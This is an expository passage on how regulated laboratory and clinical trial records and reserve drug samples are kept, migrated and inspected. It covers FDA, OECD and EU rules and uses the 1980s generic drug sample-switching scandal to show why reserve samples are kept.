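The pesticide rule has no upper limit, and records must be kept for as long as the sponsor holds a permit to which the study is pertinent. The ten years for chemicals run from the test rule, so a laboratory that submits a study four years after the rule has to keep its records for only six more. If the EPA negotiated the testing instead of ordering it, the ten years start when the agency publishes its acceptance of the agreement. For testing submitted under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers new chemicals, the period is five years from submission.

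The OECD Principles set no fixed retention period. According to FDA's *Records and Reports*, which compares the American and OECD rules, the Principles call for documenting the "final disposition" of study materials when no period is required. In Document 15, the OECD strongly recommends keeping the records of safety studies for as long as an authority might ask for an audit. Where no authority has set a period, it recommends keeping them for at least three inspection cycles, which would be six years if inspectors came every two years.

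### After the FDA's period ends

A drug approved in June 2022 may stay on sale for decades. If doctors begin to report liver damage in 2030, the FDA can still read the report on the animal study, but the laboratory may have lawfully destroyed the individual measurements and the audit trail in 2024. Nobody could check whether the report had left out sick animals. The FDA would have to rely on new evidence, such as patients' records or a repeat of the study.

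The short retention period also limits what investigators can do when they discover that a laboratory has been dishonest for years. If today's rule had applied to IBT, the company could legally have discarded the records of many studies behind products approved before April 1974, two years before the inspectors arrived. The FDA would have had good reason to distrust those studies but no way to tell which were sound.

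Other regulators have chosen much longer periods than the FDA's two years after approval. European Union law, for example, requires sponsors to keep the main file of a clinical trial for 25 years. The shorter period reduces storage costs and may be enough if the FDA does all its checking before approval.

Section 58.195 does not override any longer retention period in the FDA's other regulations, and companies also have their own reasons to keep records beyond the FDA's minimum. A company that sells its drug in several countries may face an audit in any of them. It may also want to use an old study to support a new use of the drug. If patients sue over a side effect, the records may show that the laboratory did its work properly.

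They may also show that it did not. IBT's letters about the PCB study came to light through litigation, and a company that expects its records to look bad has an incentive to destroy them on the first permitted day. Regulators therefore cannot rely on voluntary storage for the studies they would most want to re-examine. Under Document 15, the laboratory's management and, where applicable, the sponsor should authorise any disposal beforehand, and the reasons should be recorded, so an inspector who arrived after the disposal would still learn who had approved it.

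### Keeping electronic records readable

A weight sheet on paper, kept in a dry room, will probably still be readable in 20 years. Reading an electronic record requires a sound disk or tape, a device that can read it, a program that can open the file and a computer that can run the program. Riggsbee lists Advanced Digital Recording, which lasted only from 1999 to 2003, among the storage formats that have gone out of use. A laboratory that used it for a study submitted in 2002 could have had to keep the data until 2007, four years after the format disappeared.

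The usual solution is migration, which means moving records to a newer medium, format or system. In its document 17, the OECD expects the laboratory to document the migration and show that it did not alter the data. If the data go to a new medium, staff must verify that the copy is exact before they destroy the original. They can do this by comparing the two files' checksums, which are short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. If one character has changed, the checksums will almost certainly differ.

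Changing the format is more difficult. Converting an instrument's own file to a PDF counts as migration, but the new file will have a different checksum even if every number in it is right. Staff therefore have to compare the contents, including the links between each value, its audit trail and any electronic signature. If rat 37's weight of 312 grams reaches the new system without the audit trail entry showing that it replaced 321, the migration has lost part of the record.

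If data cannot be migrated electronically, document 15 allows migration to paper. This may do little harm to a list of body weights and their corrections, but a chromatogram kept only on paper could not be reprocessed later.

A laboratory can also keep the old program, and document 17 calls for this where the software is necessary to read or reconstruct the data. The program may need an operating system that no current computer can run. Riggsbee suggests maintaining the old hardware or software, either physically or in a virtual version, where a modern computer imitates the old one. The OECD also suggests considering open formats, which do not depend on a single manufacturer's software. These are more likely to remain readable, but a laboratory should check that the open version still holds details such as the integration settings.

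### Read-only records and restoration tests

Archived files also have to stay unchanged. Some laboratories move them to a separate archive system, while others leave them in the working database and mark them as archived. Document 15 permits both, as long as nobody can alter or delete the records without detection. Viewing a locked file does not count as retrieving it, so management can let many people read archived data without the loan procedure that paper records require.

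In one arrangement described in the FAQ, the study director, study staff and quality assurance can only read the archived data, while the archivist has full rights. IT staff often run the system as well. The OECD would prefer them to work under the archivist, but accepts that modern companies are rarely organised this way and asks for written procedures or service agreements instead. Read-only access prevents the people who did the study from changing the data, but the laboratory needs other controls, such as an audit trail, for those who run the system.

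Laboratories must also guard against losing data, and a back-up is useful only if someone can restore it. Document 17 calls for checks that stored data are restorable, readable and accurate. Riggsbee recommends confirming that each back-up has finished and doing a trial restoration. For the rat study, staff could restore the files to a different computer and open the record for rat 37, where they should find both weights, the reason for the change and Moreau's user name. A message that the back-up is complete is weaker evidence than a trial restoration, because software can copy a damaged file without warning.

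### Archives in the cloud

With cloud hosting, the records are on another company's servers, possibly at an address the laboratory does not know. OECD's *Advisory Document on GLP & Cloud Computing* (2023), a supplement to document 17, leaves the laboratory's management responsible for compliance and the archivist responsible for the archive. The archivist may need technical help but must still ensure that someone controls access, indexes the records and periodically checks that they are intact and readable.

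The laboratory's contract with the provider should prohibit the provider and its subcontractors from accessing, changing, deleting or manually moving data without written authorisation from the laboratory's management. It should also name the subcontractors and give inspectors access to the provider's relevant documents. The laboratory has to check the archived data itself. Where the provider also runs the software, the OECD does not accept the provider's periodic reports as a substitute for these checks.

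Some national authorities require the location of a cloud archive so that they can verify it physically. However, according to the OECD's FAQ, a laboratory may answer an inspector's request from a company archive in another country if it can retrieve all the required records.

The contract must also cover what happens when it ends, when the laboratory faces much the same problem as a sponsor whose laboratory has closed. The OECD wants the laboratory to have the right to recover all its data and metadata, including audit trails, in a readable and convertible format, and to test the recovery where possible before relying on the system. The provider must then irreversibly destroy its own copies and certify this if the laboratory asks. Staff should open and check the returned files before the provider destroys its copies, because it can't resend them afterwards.

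## Keeping samples of the tested product

The archive could hold every record of the rat study and still not show what the rats swallowed. Suppose the sponsor sent the wrong powder in a jar labelled with the right name and batch number. The technicians would dose the rats as the protocol required and honestly copy the name from the label, so their records would all agree. The chromatograph might not reveal the mistake either, because the laboratory may have calibrated it with powder from the same jar. Someone would have to analyse the powder to find out what it was, which is possible only if the laboratory kept a sample.

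### Tissues, slides and body fluids

Laboratories also keep specimens, materials taken from the animals for examination. After the rats in the 90-day study die, technicians preserve pieces of liver in formalin and embed them in wax blocks. They then cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them on glass slides. The pathologist's diagnosis is a judgement about what the slides show, and a signed report does not prove it right. If the slides are archived, a second pathologist can check the diagnosis in 2029 by looking at the same cells. If the stain has faded, a technician can cut a fresh slice from the block. Body weights cannot be rechecked this way, because nobody can weigh the rats again.

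Part 58 exempts wet specimens of body fluids from archiving, so the laboratory may keep only the measurements. This makes it harder to detect from the archive a fraud like IBT's Magic Pencil study, which reported results for blood and urine that nobody had collected. Missing tubes would not be evidence of fraud today, so an inspector would have to look for the collection sheets and the analyser's original files instead.

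Other material spoils more slowly. Under section 58.195, a laboratory has to keep organs in formalin, samples of the test product and similarly fragile preparations only as long as their quality "affords evaluation", and never longer than the ordinary retention periods. A decayed organ is of little use as evidence, but the laboratory decides when a specimen has become useless, and it may want to discard one that shows something unwelcome.

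### Reserve samples in animal studies

If a study lasts more than four weeks, section 58.105 requires a reserve sample from each batch of the test article (the product under test) and of the control article. This applies to the 90-day rat study, where the control article is the liquid given to the untreated group. If the sponsor supplied two batches of the compound, the laboratory would need a sample of each, because an impurity in the second batch might explain liver damage that appeared only late in the study.

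Section 58.105 does not specify how large the sample must be or how it must be chosen. A sample kept under this rule may be enough to resolve an accidental mix-up, but it gives less protection against a sponsor that deliberately sends the wrong product, as some American generic drug makers did in the 1980s.

### The generic drug scandal

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of an established drug can rely on a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the original trials. The study tests whether the copy reaches the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the brand-name product. Typically, volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. The company often hires a contract research organization (CRO) to run the study and sends it the capsules. If the company fears that its own product will fail, it can send the brand-name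 drug disguised as its own, and the study will almost certainly succeed with genuine blood results.

Vitarine Pharmaceuticals of New York acknowledged that it had won approval for its generic version of Dyazide, SmithKline's blood pressure drug, by putting the brand-name drug in its own capsules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*. Representative John Dingell, whose House subcommittee was investigating generic drug approvals, said SmithKline's product had been "compared to itself".

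Bolar Pharmaceutical, also of New York, had done the same with its own version of Dyazide. PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, tested the capsules in late 1986, and the FDA approved the product in August 1987. According to *BOLAR, VITARINE AND EXECS RAISFELD AND JORDAN INDICTED*, a report in the drug industry newsletter The Pink Sheet, the two companies had the only approved generics of Dyazide between February 1988 and April 1989. Bolar sold more than $65 million worth in that time and Vitarine more than $10 million, so patients were taking products that had not been tested in the studies used to approve them.

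PharmaKinetics had suspected a Bolar product before. In a 1982 letter, it told Bolar it believed the tablets Bolar had sent were Mellaril, a brand-name psychiatric drug, and not Bolar's generic copy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989). Laboratory staff had looked at four batches of tablets and refused to test them. Bolar then sent tablets that appeared legitimate, the study went ahead, and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA found the letter in 1989.

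The Dyazide substitution came to light because PharmaKinetics had kept some of the capsules. The Pink Sheet's *PHARMAKINETICS FORMER CHIEF SCIENTIST PERKAL PLEADS GUILTY* includes a court's statement of facts about the events of June 1989. Mark Perkal, the laboratory's chief scientist, heard about Vitarine on 23 June and decided to check Bolar's samples. Their colour was closer to SmithKline's product than to Bolar's. On 27 June two Bolar officials came to Baltimore, admitted the substitution and asked to exchange the capsules before the FDA could collect them. Perkal repeatedly refused. The officials threatened to take away Bolar's business, leave past work unpaid and bring PharmaKinetics down with them if Bolar fell. Perkal gave in, and one of the officials switched the capsules on 28 June. FDA investigators collected the samples two days later.

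Perkal first denied knowing of any substitution but later cooperated with prosecutors and pleaded guilty to obstructing justice in June 1991. PharmaKinetics pleaded guilty to the same charge and agreed to pay $200,000. Bolar had pleaded guilty to 20 counts of fraud that March and agreed to a $10 million fine. Its former president, Robert Shulman, pleaded guilty to several crimes and went to prison. Steven Colton, who had run research at Vitarine, was sentenced to 27 months for false statements and for substituting six brand-name drugs for Vitarine's copies.

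Par Pharmaceutical also deceived the FDA about a sample, though perhaps for a different reason. In July 1989, one of its founders gave an FDA investigator capsules or tablets from current production instead of the bioavailability test sample the investigator had asked to see. According to Citeline's *PAR's GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH*, Dingell suspected Par had tested a disguised brand-name product. The FDA thought Par might have made the switch to hide a missing ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. The Pink Sheet's *SUPERPHARM BIO SAMPLE SWITCH ALLEGED* reported that by September five firms had been publicly suspected of switching products in bioequivalence studies, but the agency had confirmed only two cases.

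### Choosing the reserve

In November 1990 an interim FDA rule made reserve samples compulsory for bioequivalence studies that companies need for approval, and for certain related studies of how much of a drug reaches the blood. *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) made the rule final with minor changes. The requirements, in sections 320.38 and 320.63 of title 21, apply to both the test product and the reference product.

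The sponsor sends the testing site more of each product than the study needs, and the site chooses at random what to use and what to keep in reserve. The sponsor must not set the reserve aside beforehand, because it could then send disguised brand-name tablets for the volunteers and its own tablets for the reserve.

FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) includes an example with five sites. Each site receives two shipments, each with 31 bottles of the test product and 31 of the reference product, and each bottle holds 14 tablets. From every shipment, the site keeps one randomly chosen bottle of each product and uses the rest. Together, the sites keep ten bottles, or 140 tablets, of each product.

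Suppose a dishonest sponsor fills 30 of the 31 test bottles with the disguised brand and puts its own generic in the last one, hoping that the site will pick that bottle for the reserve. The chance of this is 1 in 31, or about 3 percent, for a single shipment. The sponsor could improve its odds by adding more bottles of the generic, but then more volunteers would take the product it was trying to keep out of the study. Even if half the bottles in every shipment contained the generic, the chance that all ten reserve bottles did would be only:

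(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

This protection disappears if the sponsor can tell the site which bottles to keep. FDA inspectors have found sponsors choosing the reserve containers with the same computer systems that assign treatments. The FDA advises against this and against numbering the containers in advance for particular volunteers.

The agency has changed its advice on when sites should choose the reserve samples. In 1993 it described sites picking what they needed for the study and keeping the rest as the reserve. By 2024 inspectors had found that some sites had too little left over, or had stored it in several open containers. The 2024 guidance recommends choosing the reserve before dosing begins, except where the site receives a single bulk bottle. The agency issued that guidance as a draft, except for the section on quantities.

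In a blinded study, the people giving the doses are not supposed to know which product is which, so the site keeps complete sets of samples, each containing every treatment under coded labels. The sponsor supplies a sealed code that the FDA can open if necessary.

### Custody, quantity and time

Drug companies told the FDA that they should hold the reserves themselves, since they made the product and some clinics had no suitable storage. The FDA refused, because a sponsor with custody could swap or alter the samples. The organisation that performs the study must keep them, or pay an independent third party to do so, in a restricted-access area separate from the testing. If a CRO closes, its reserves must go to an independent third party, whereas under Part 58 a closed laboratory's records go to the sponsor.

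A sponsor that runs its own study may keep the reserve samples itself. In that case, the 2024 draft calls for a separate storage area, a record of who enters it and why, and an unbroken chain of custody.

Independent custody would not by itself have stopped Bolar. PharmaKinetics was a separate company and held the capsules on its own premises, but it depended on Bolar for business. An outside storage firm that didn't depend on Bolar would have been harder to threaten. Collecting the samples earlier would also have helped. The FDA collected Bolar's reserve samples almost two years after approving the drug, but it now ordinarily collects them during an inspection before approval.

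The regulation requires enough of each product for the FDA to perform "five times all of the release tests", the tests a manufacturer carries out before it sells a batch. The FDA chose these tests as a way to set the quantity and did not intend to run them on the reserves. As its methods improved, it needed less material. Since March 2024 it has generally not enforced the five-times requirement if the sites in a human study together keep, for each product, at least 30 single-dose units, such as tablets, or three multi-dose units, such as tubes of cream. The sites must keep at least one unopened container from every shipment, so a cream study with ten sites and five shipments to each would need 50 tubes of each product. For laboratory bioequivalence studies without volunteers, the minimums apply to each batch.

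Reserve samples must be kept for five years after approval or, if the FDA does not approve the application, five years after the study ends. Companies objected that many products would expire before then. The agency replied that it did not inspect every study before approval and might have questions later. It estimated that the rule would cost about $100,000 a year in total for some 360 applications, mostly for buying the reference products.

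If a company or CRO refuses to hand over reserves, the FDA may reject the application or withdraw an approval. If a site keeps no samples, the agency may leave that site's data out of its assessment, and the sponsor may have to repeat the study. Even so, the FDA described missing reserves as a frequent inspection finding in 2024. Many sites had sent their samples back to the sponsor. Some doctors who ran studies in their own clinics did not realise that the rule applied to them.

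### Comparing a stored sample

A generic and its brand-name original contain the same active ingredient, so finding that ingredient in a stored tablet does not identify the maker. FDA chemists therefore look at the other ingredients, because the two products usually have different fillers, binders or lubricants, and sometimes one contains a unique tracer ingredient. The agency also photographs tablets and capsules to record their shape, colour and markings.

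The chemists can compare the stored test product with the stored reference product and with the generic on sale. In an honest study, the test product's composition should differ from the reference and match the generic. If it matches the reference, the sponsor probably sent the brand-name drug for testing. A difference from the generic on sale is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because the company may have changed its formula after the study, with the FDA's permission. These comparisons can still work after the expiry date, when measuring the drug's strength might mean little.

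The capsules that Bolar put into PharmaKinetics' store would have passed both comparisons, because they were Bolar's product. The FDA's chemists could have determined what the capsules contained, but not that they had been in the store for only two days. The 2024 draft therefore asks for transfer records that trace the samples from the sponsor to the site and into storage, with dates, quantities and batch numbers.

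A stored sample also cannot show that a volunteer's dose came from the same batch, because the volunteer swallowed one tablet and the site kept another. A blood test can confirm that the volunteer took the active ingredient, but not which product it came from, since both contain it. The draft does not require sites in human studies to keep a sample from every batch, so a shipment with two batches may leave a reserve from only one. To avoid this, the FDA recommends sending a single batch in each shipment. For studies that sponsors perform themselves, it also recommends having a staff member, such as a nurse, witness both the random selection and the dosing.

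Whoever releases a reserve sample to the FDA must give a written assurance that it came from the same supply as the product used in the study. Companies pointed out that the person signing, perhaps years later, might know this only from the files. The FDA agreed, and the final rule requires an assurance only to the signer's "best knowledge and belief".

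## Records of clinical trials

Trials in people are harder to reconstruct than the rat study, which left its records in one building. To test the compound as a blood pressure drug, the sponsor might need 600 patients at 40 hospitals in several countries. Each hospital keeps its own charts, on paper or in its own software, mainly to treat patients. The sponsor needs the measurements in those charts but is not supposed to learn the patients' identities. An inspector may therefore need records from the sponsor, the hospital and several outside firms to reconstruct one patient's part in the trial.

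The international standard for clinical trial records is ICH E6(R3), the third revision of the guideline on good clinical practice. It is published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug industry associations write common guidelines. The full text is available from the European Union's medicines regulator, the European Medicines Agency, as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The main part took effect in the EU in July 2025, and an annex on newer methods, such as trial visits in patients' homes, follows in January 2027. The FDA published the main part in September 2025. Its Federal Register notice (2025) describes the guidance as non-binding, so a company may use a different approach if it still meets the legal requirements.

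### From the hospital chart to the submission

On 14 April 2026, the seventh patient at hospital 12 comes in for the week 12 visit. The protocol requires a seated blood pressure reading after five minutes' rest. The nurse measures a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 156 on arrival and 148 after the rest, and enters both in the hospital's electronic chart with the times. The chart is the source record, the trial's equivalent of raw data, and the ALCOA criteria apply to it. The hospital's investigator should have decided before the trial began which records would count as source records and where staff would keep them.

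Every later version of a number in the trial records depends on the patient's chart, so a false entry in the chart would pass through all the later steps unchanged. A reviewer who doubts an entry can check it against other hospital records, such as the appointment list.

An automatic blood pressure cuff detects small oscillations in pressure and calculates the reading from them. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) does not require the hospital to keep the unprocessed signal if the calculation is built into the device and can be validated. The first permanent record counts as the source. A chromatogram needs fuller records because an analyst can move its baseline by hand.

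The nurse then types 148 into the case report form, which has a field for each item the protocol requires and identifies the patient only as 12-007. The form has one field for systolic pressure, so the 156 stays in the hospital chart. A monitor, who checks trial sites for the sponsor, can compare the form with the chart and see from the times that 148 was the right reading to report. With only the form, the monitor could not rule out that the nurse had picked the lower number.

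Data from the form go into the sponsor's database. If a value looks wrong, the sponsor can ask the hospital about it, and the audit trail records any change that follows. Under E6(R3), the sponsor should not change the investigator's entry unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed to it in advance. A reviewer can check the database against the chart and the investigator's own copy of the data.

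Before the final analysis, the sponsor restricts editing. In a blinded trial, this should happen before anyone reveals which patients received the drug, because a person who knew could correct only the errors that made the drug look bad. A program then subtracts the patient's starting value of 162:

148 − 162 = −14

The analysis table contains this −14 and a row for each of the other patients. A statistician can check the table by running the sponsor's archived program on the same data. The statistician can also look for missing rows, because the analysis plan should have stated in advance which patients to include.

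The submission might report that systolic pressure fell by an average of 12.0 among the 300 patients on the drug. If someone had changed the 148 to 138 in the database, the average would have moved by only:

10 ÷ 300 = 0.03

If a trial's analysis table wrongly lists a value of 148 for patient 12-007, no reader of the report would notice. A regulator with the table can recalculate the average, but that only checks the arithmetic. To check the value itself, an inspector has to use the patient code to find the chart at the hospital.

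### Essential records and the trial master file

E6(R3) uses the term essential records for the documents and data that allow someone to judge how a trial was run and whether its results are reliable. It gives 28 criteria for recognising them and a long table of examples, including the signed protocol, consent forms, drug shipping records and analysis programs. The sponsor and the investigator each keep these records in a repository called a trial master file, and the investigator's is also known as the investigator site file.

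Whoever creates a record generally keeps the original. The sponsor keeps its statistical programs and its monitors' reports, while the investigator keeps the source records, the signed consent forms and the list that links each participant's code to a name. Both should record where the essential records are. Otherwise, an inspector looking for participant 12-007's chart might have to search a hospital archive, a clinic's computer and a storage firm's warehouse.

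The sponsor also keeps samples of the drug, at least until it has finished analysing the trial data. This is a weaker safeguard than the FDA's rule for bioequivalence studies, under which the sponsor normally does not hold the reserve samples.

### The investigator's independent copy

A sponsor with the only copy of a database could change the 148 and, if it also controlled the audit trail, remove the evidence of the change. E6(R3) therefore rules out exclusive sponsor control of data in case report forms and similar tools. The European Medicines Agency applies this throughout the trial, so it must always be possible to check the sponsor's data against a copy the sponsor does not control.

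How the investigator gets that copy also matters. Many sponsors pay a vendor to host the database. If the vendor sends the hospital's copy through the sponsor, the sponsor could alter the file on the way, and the two versions would still match. The agency accepts neither this arrangement nor a server run by a vendor that is not independent of the sponsor. Investigators should be able to download their own copy throughout the trial, without advanced technical skills. A sponsor may use another technical safeguard, such as a tamper-proof ledger shared among several parties, if it can justify the choice.

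The blood pressure reading can be checked against the hospital chart. When patients report their headaches in a phone app, the app's record is the source, so there may be nothing to check it against. If the sponsor alone controlled the server, it could change "severe" to "mild" and the change could go undetected. The independent copy is most valuable for this kind of data.

An investigator may hold a copy of the data without having read it. The agency expects investigators to sign off their data at set milestones, and says that a single signature just before the database closes is rarely enough. By then it is too late to correct whatever caused the errors. Earlier signatures help only if the investigator looks at the data before signing.

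When a hospital starts a trial itself, the sponsor and the investigator belong to the same institution. The agency gives an example of an acceptable arrangement in which a central IT department hosts the data and has no other part in running the trial. The institution should justify the host's degree of independence in advance.

### Certified copies

Hospitals scan paper charts and discard them, and vendors shut down old databases. When a copy permanently replaces an essential record, E6(R3) calls for a certified copy. Someone must have verified, with a dated signature or through a validated process, that the copy contains the same information as the original, including any relevant metadata. A monitor's working copy does not need to be certified because the original still exists.

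A scan of a signed letter is easy to certify, but copying an electronic record can lose information in less obvious ways. The European Medicines Agency points out that window size, browser and operating system can all affect what a web page displays. A screenshot might therefore omit something that the original user saw. If the original is a spreadsheet with formulas, the copy should preserve them, since a PDF would show the results but not how the spreadsheet calculated them. Certification establishes only that the copy matches the original, so a hospital could certify an accurate copy of a chart with an invented blood pressure.

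### Confidentiality and direct access

The code 12-007 protects the patient's identity, but it also means that nobody can confirm from the sponsor's files alone that the patient exists. An investigator paid for each patient could invent one and supply plausible readings. Under E6(R3), the essential records therefore include evidence that the patients existed, and monitors, auditors and inspectors have direct access to the source records. They may examine, analyse and verify these records on site or remotely, but must take reasonable precautions to keep identities confidential. The sponsor must ensure that patients have consented to this access and that the protocol or another agreement obliges the hospital to provide it.

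For electronic records, the European Medicines Agency expects each inspector to have their own login, with full, read-only access to all relevant systems. A hospital that printed selected pages instead could leave out individual readings or the audit trail.

Regulators have more limited access to a sponsor's own audit reports. They should not routinely request these reports, because auditors may be less frank if they expect a regulator to read them. A regulator may still seek a report when it suspects serious noncompliance or during legal proceedings.

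European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many situations. According to the agency, trial participants do not have this right over their trial data because deletions would bias the results. If 12 of the 300 patients on the drug developed liver damage, the rate would be:

12 ÷ 300 = 4.0 percent

If half of those 12 left the trial and had their data erased, it would appear to be:

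6 ÷ 294 = 2.0 percent

The patients most likely to ask for their data to be deleted may be those the drug harmed, so even a few deletions could make the drug look safer than it is.

### Matching records to risk

Checking every number from 40 hospitals against its chart takes a lot of staff time, and many of the numbers hardly affect the result. E6(R3) tells sponsors to concentrate on the data that matter most to patients' safety and the reliability of the findings. In this trial, monitors might check every blood pressure but only a sample of the body weights.

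Sampling will miss some errors. If hospital 12 reports 75 body weights, five of them do not match the charts, and a monitor checks 15 at random, the chance of missing all five errors is:

60/75 × 59/74 × 58/73 × 57/72 × 56/71 = 0.32

The monitor has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one, and finding one should lead to a larger sample. The sponsor can also compare hospitals statistically. If blood pressures at one hospital vary much less than elsewhere, its staff may have rounded the readings or made them up, and a monitor can go and check the charts. The statistical comparison could catch invented readings that match an invented chart, which an ordinary comparison of form and chart would miss.

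The same flexibility applies to deciding which records to keep. In the Federal Register, the FDA classes the new guidance as deregulatory and says it simplifies the table of essential records. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals' *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026) describes favourably a move beyond physical documents toward a wider range of evidence, such as electronic files and communication logs. It also says that sponsors now face higher expectations for prompt access to records, wherever those records are and whoever manages the system. The flexibility may therefore leave sponsors with more to organise.

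The trade publisher Citeline reports that the approach is meant to make trials better and more efficient, but warns of disputes during inspections over whether a company's records are adequate and consistent. A company has to assess whether a record is essential but does not have to document the assessment, which seems likely to cause such disputes. If an inspector asks in 2030 why there are no minutes of a meeting about missing data, the company can answer that the meeting was unimportant, and it does not need a record showing that anyone thought so at the time. Companies could avoid much of this trouble by writing down their reasons anyway.

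### Audit trail review and data held by vendors

The audit trail of a large trial has far more entries than anyone can read. The European Medicines Agency expects sponsors and investigators to plan their review of it and concentrate on critical data. They should normally carry out the review while the trial is running. They should be able to export the whole trail in a form that software can search for patterns across patients and hospitals. Reviewers look for missing values, unauthorised logins, signs of manipulation and entries at unexpected times.

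A review might show that a nurse at hospital 12 entered 40 blood pressures between 11 and 11:30 on a Sunday night. If the nurse was catching up on copying from the charts, the charts should contain the same readings with the times of the visits. But the late entries would be much harder to explain if the case report form was the source record, because the nurse should have recorded each pressure during the visit.

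The vendor that hosts the database often holds the audit trail too. Sponsors and investigators can delegate this work but remain fully responsible for the integrity and confidentiality of the data. The agency expects records held by a vendor to be as available as those the sponsor holds itself. It advises against using a vendor that refuses access to important system documents or will not support audits and inspections. Contracts should also secure access to the data if the vendor goes bankrupt. They should specify which problems the vendor must report immediately, since EU law gives the sponsor seven days to notify the authorities of a serious breach.

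In a notice to sponsors, the European Medicines Agency allows them to rely on a vendor's documents instead of repeating all of the vendor's technical testing, if they have assessed that testing as adequate. Inspectors can then ask to see the assessment.

A vendor will eventually want to shut the database down. If the sponsor may soon use the trial in a marketing application, the agency recommends keeping the database live. Otherwise, it should be possible to restore the database, including its audit trails and automatic checks, from the archived files. If that is no longer possible, the data and audit trails must at least remain in files that a user can sort and search.

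The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* covers contracts of this kind, which must guarantee the investigator control of patient data and continuous access to it, even after the database closes. Investigators can use a list of common deviations to decide what to check, but not to estimate what share of trials has deficient records. Even a count of inspection findings would be hard to interpret. A missing signature and an invented patient could each count as one finding, and inspectors who chose hospitals they already suspected would find more problems than they would at an average hospital.

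### How long trial records last

E6(R3) leaves retention periods to national and regional law, and the American and European periods differ greatly. In the United States, section 312.57 of title 21 applies to sponsors and section 312.62 to investigators. Both set a minimum of two years after the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA does not approve it, the two years generally run from the end of the testing, once the agency has been notified. In the EU, Article 58 of Regulation 536/2014 requires the sponsor and the investigator to archive the trial master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. If this trial ends in March 2027 and the FDA approves the drug in June 2029, the periods are:

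| Records | Minimum period | Earliest disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's records, United States | Two years after approval | June 2031 |
| Investigator's records, United States | Two years after approval | June 2031 |
| Trial master file, EU | 25 years after the trial ends | March 2052 |
| Patients' medical files, EU | Set by national law | Depends on the country |

Under the shorter American period, as under the FDA's rule for animal studies, a side effect may emerge after the records are gone. The European period covers most of the time in which a side effect is likely to emerge, but keeping electronic files readable for 25 years costs money.

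The European Medicines Agency expects a sponsor to consider the rules wherever it ran the trial and wherever it may submit the data, so a sponsor that works in several countries cannot simply choose the shortest retention period. Investigators should keep their records until the legal period ends or the sponsor tells them the records are no longer needed, whichever is later. An investigator may have retired by then, so the hospital has to tell the sponsor who has taken over responsibility for the files.

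Under Article 58, national law determines how long patients' medical files are kept. In a country that requires less than 25 years, a hospital could lawfully destroy patient 12-007's chart while the case report form remained in the archive. An inspector could then confirm that the nurse had reported 148, but could no longer see the 156 reading or when she took the two measurements.

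## How quality assurance staff and inspectors reconstruct a study

The laboratory's own quality assurance unit and government inspectors both check a GLP study against its records. The quality assurance unit visits while the test animals are alive and later compares the report with the raw data. An inspector usually comes after the study has ended, sometimes years after, and has to work from what the laboratory kept and what its staff can explain.

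### The quality assurance unit

Section 58.35 of FDA's Part 58 requires the quality assurance unit to inspect each study often enough to "assure the integrity of the study". If the unit finds a problem likely to affect the study, it must tell the study director and the laboratory's management immediately. It also sends them regular written reports, even when it has found no problems.

The unit's staff must be separate from the people running the study they check. According to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), the notice that amended Part 58, this separation applies to one study at a time. A technician who weighs rats in one study may check another that she has no part in, so a laboratory with few employees does not need a permanent unit. The FDA wanted the checkers to act candidly and without a conflict of interest. That may be hard in a very small laboratory, where staff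 might hesitate to criticise a colleague who could later check their own work.

Someone from the quality assurance unit who watches the work can see things that no record will show later. When K. Moreau weighs the rats on 16 March, that person can watch whether she reads each rat's identification before putting it on the balance. If she mixed up two rats, both recorded weights would still be plausible, and an inspector in 2028 would have no reason to question either.

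The original rule required the unit to inspect every phase of a study, such as mixing the doses, dosing and weighing, and to return every three months if the study lasted more than six months. The FDA dropped this timetable in 1987 because its inspections had shown that toxicology testing was much better than it had expected in 1976, and it thought a few thorough visits would find more than many quick ones. Two comments on the proposal warned that firms trying to cut costs would comply less. The unit must still visit every study at least once while work is under way, however short the study, and must cover all the phases across a series of studies. The unit may therefore not have watched the step that went wrong in the 90-day rat study.

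The quality assurance unit compares the final report with the raw data by tracing a sample of the results. In May 1979 the FDA held briefings for about 800 people from laboratories and published its answers to their questions as *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979). The FDA noted that a long study can produce several hundred thousand observations, so it expected the unit to choose the sample at random and leave the calculations to the scientists who had made them. It set no acceptable error rate.

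A random sample is good at finding widespread carelessness. If one number in every hundred is wrong and the unit traces 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

If someone has changed a single number in a report that contains 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. The quality assurance unit can do better by always checking the most important results, such as the liver findings, and sampling the rest.

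The signed statement that the unit adds to the report lists the dates of its inspections and the dates it reported its findings. In the 1980s the FDA proposed that the statement also list the phases inspected. Eleven comments objected, mostly because of the paperwork, and the agency dropped the proposal because the unit already had to record the phases elsewhere. The rat study's report therefore shows that the unit visited on 16 March, but a reader has to ask for the unit's own records to learn that it watched the weighing.

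All this checking costs money. At the 1979 briefings, the FDA passed on an estimate from the president of a large contract laboratory. He said the price of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and he attributed half of the increase, or about $85,000, to GLP as a whole. He had an interest in the figure, and the FDA had made no estimate of its own.

### The master schedule

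The quality assurance unit keeps a copy of the master schedule, the laboratory's list of all its GLP studies. For each study, the schedule must give the product, the animals or cells used, the type of study, the starting date, the current status, the sponsor and the study director. The laboratory may use a code for the sponsor if it will tell the FDA the sponsor's name.

The schedule lists studies by product, so all the laboratory's studies of one compound appear together. For the compound in the rat study, an inspector who arrives in April 2027 might find these entries:

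| Study | Type | Started | Status | Sponsor | Study director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-118 | Rat, 90 days | 8 September 2025 | Terminated 24 November 2025 at sponsor's request | Code 14 | L. Weber |
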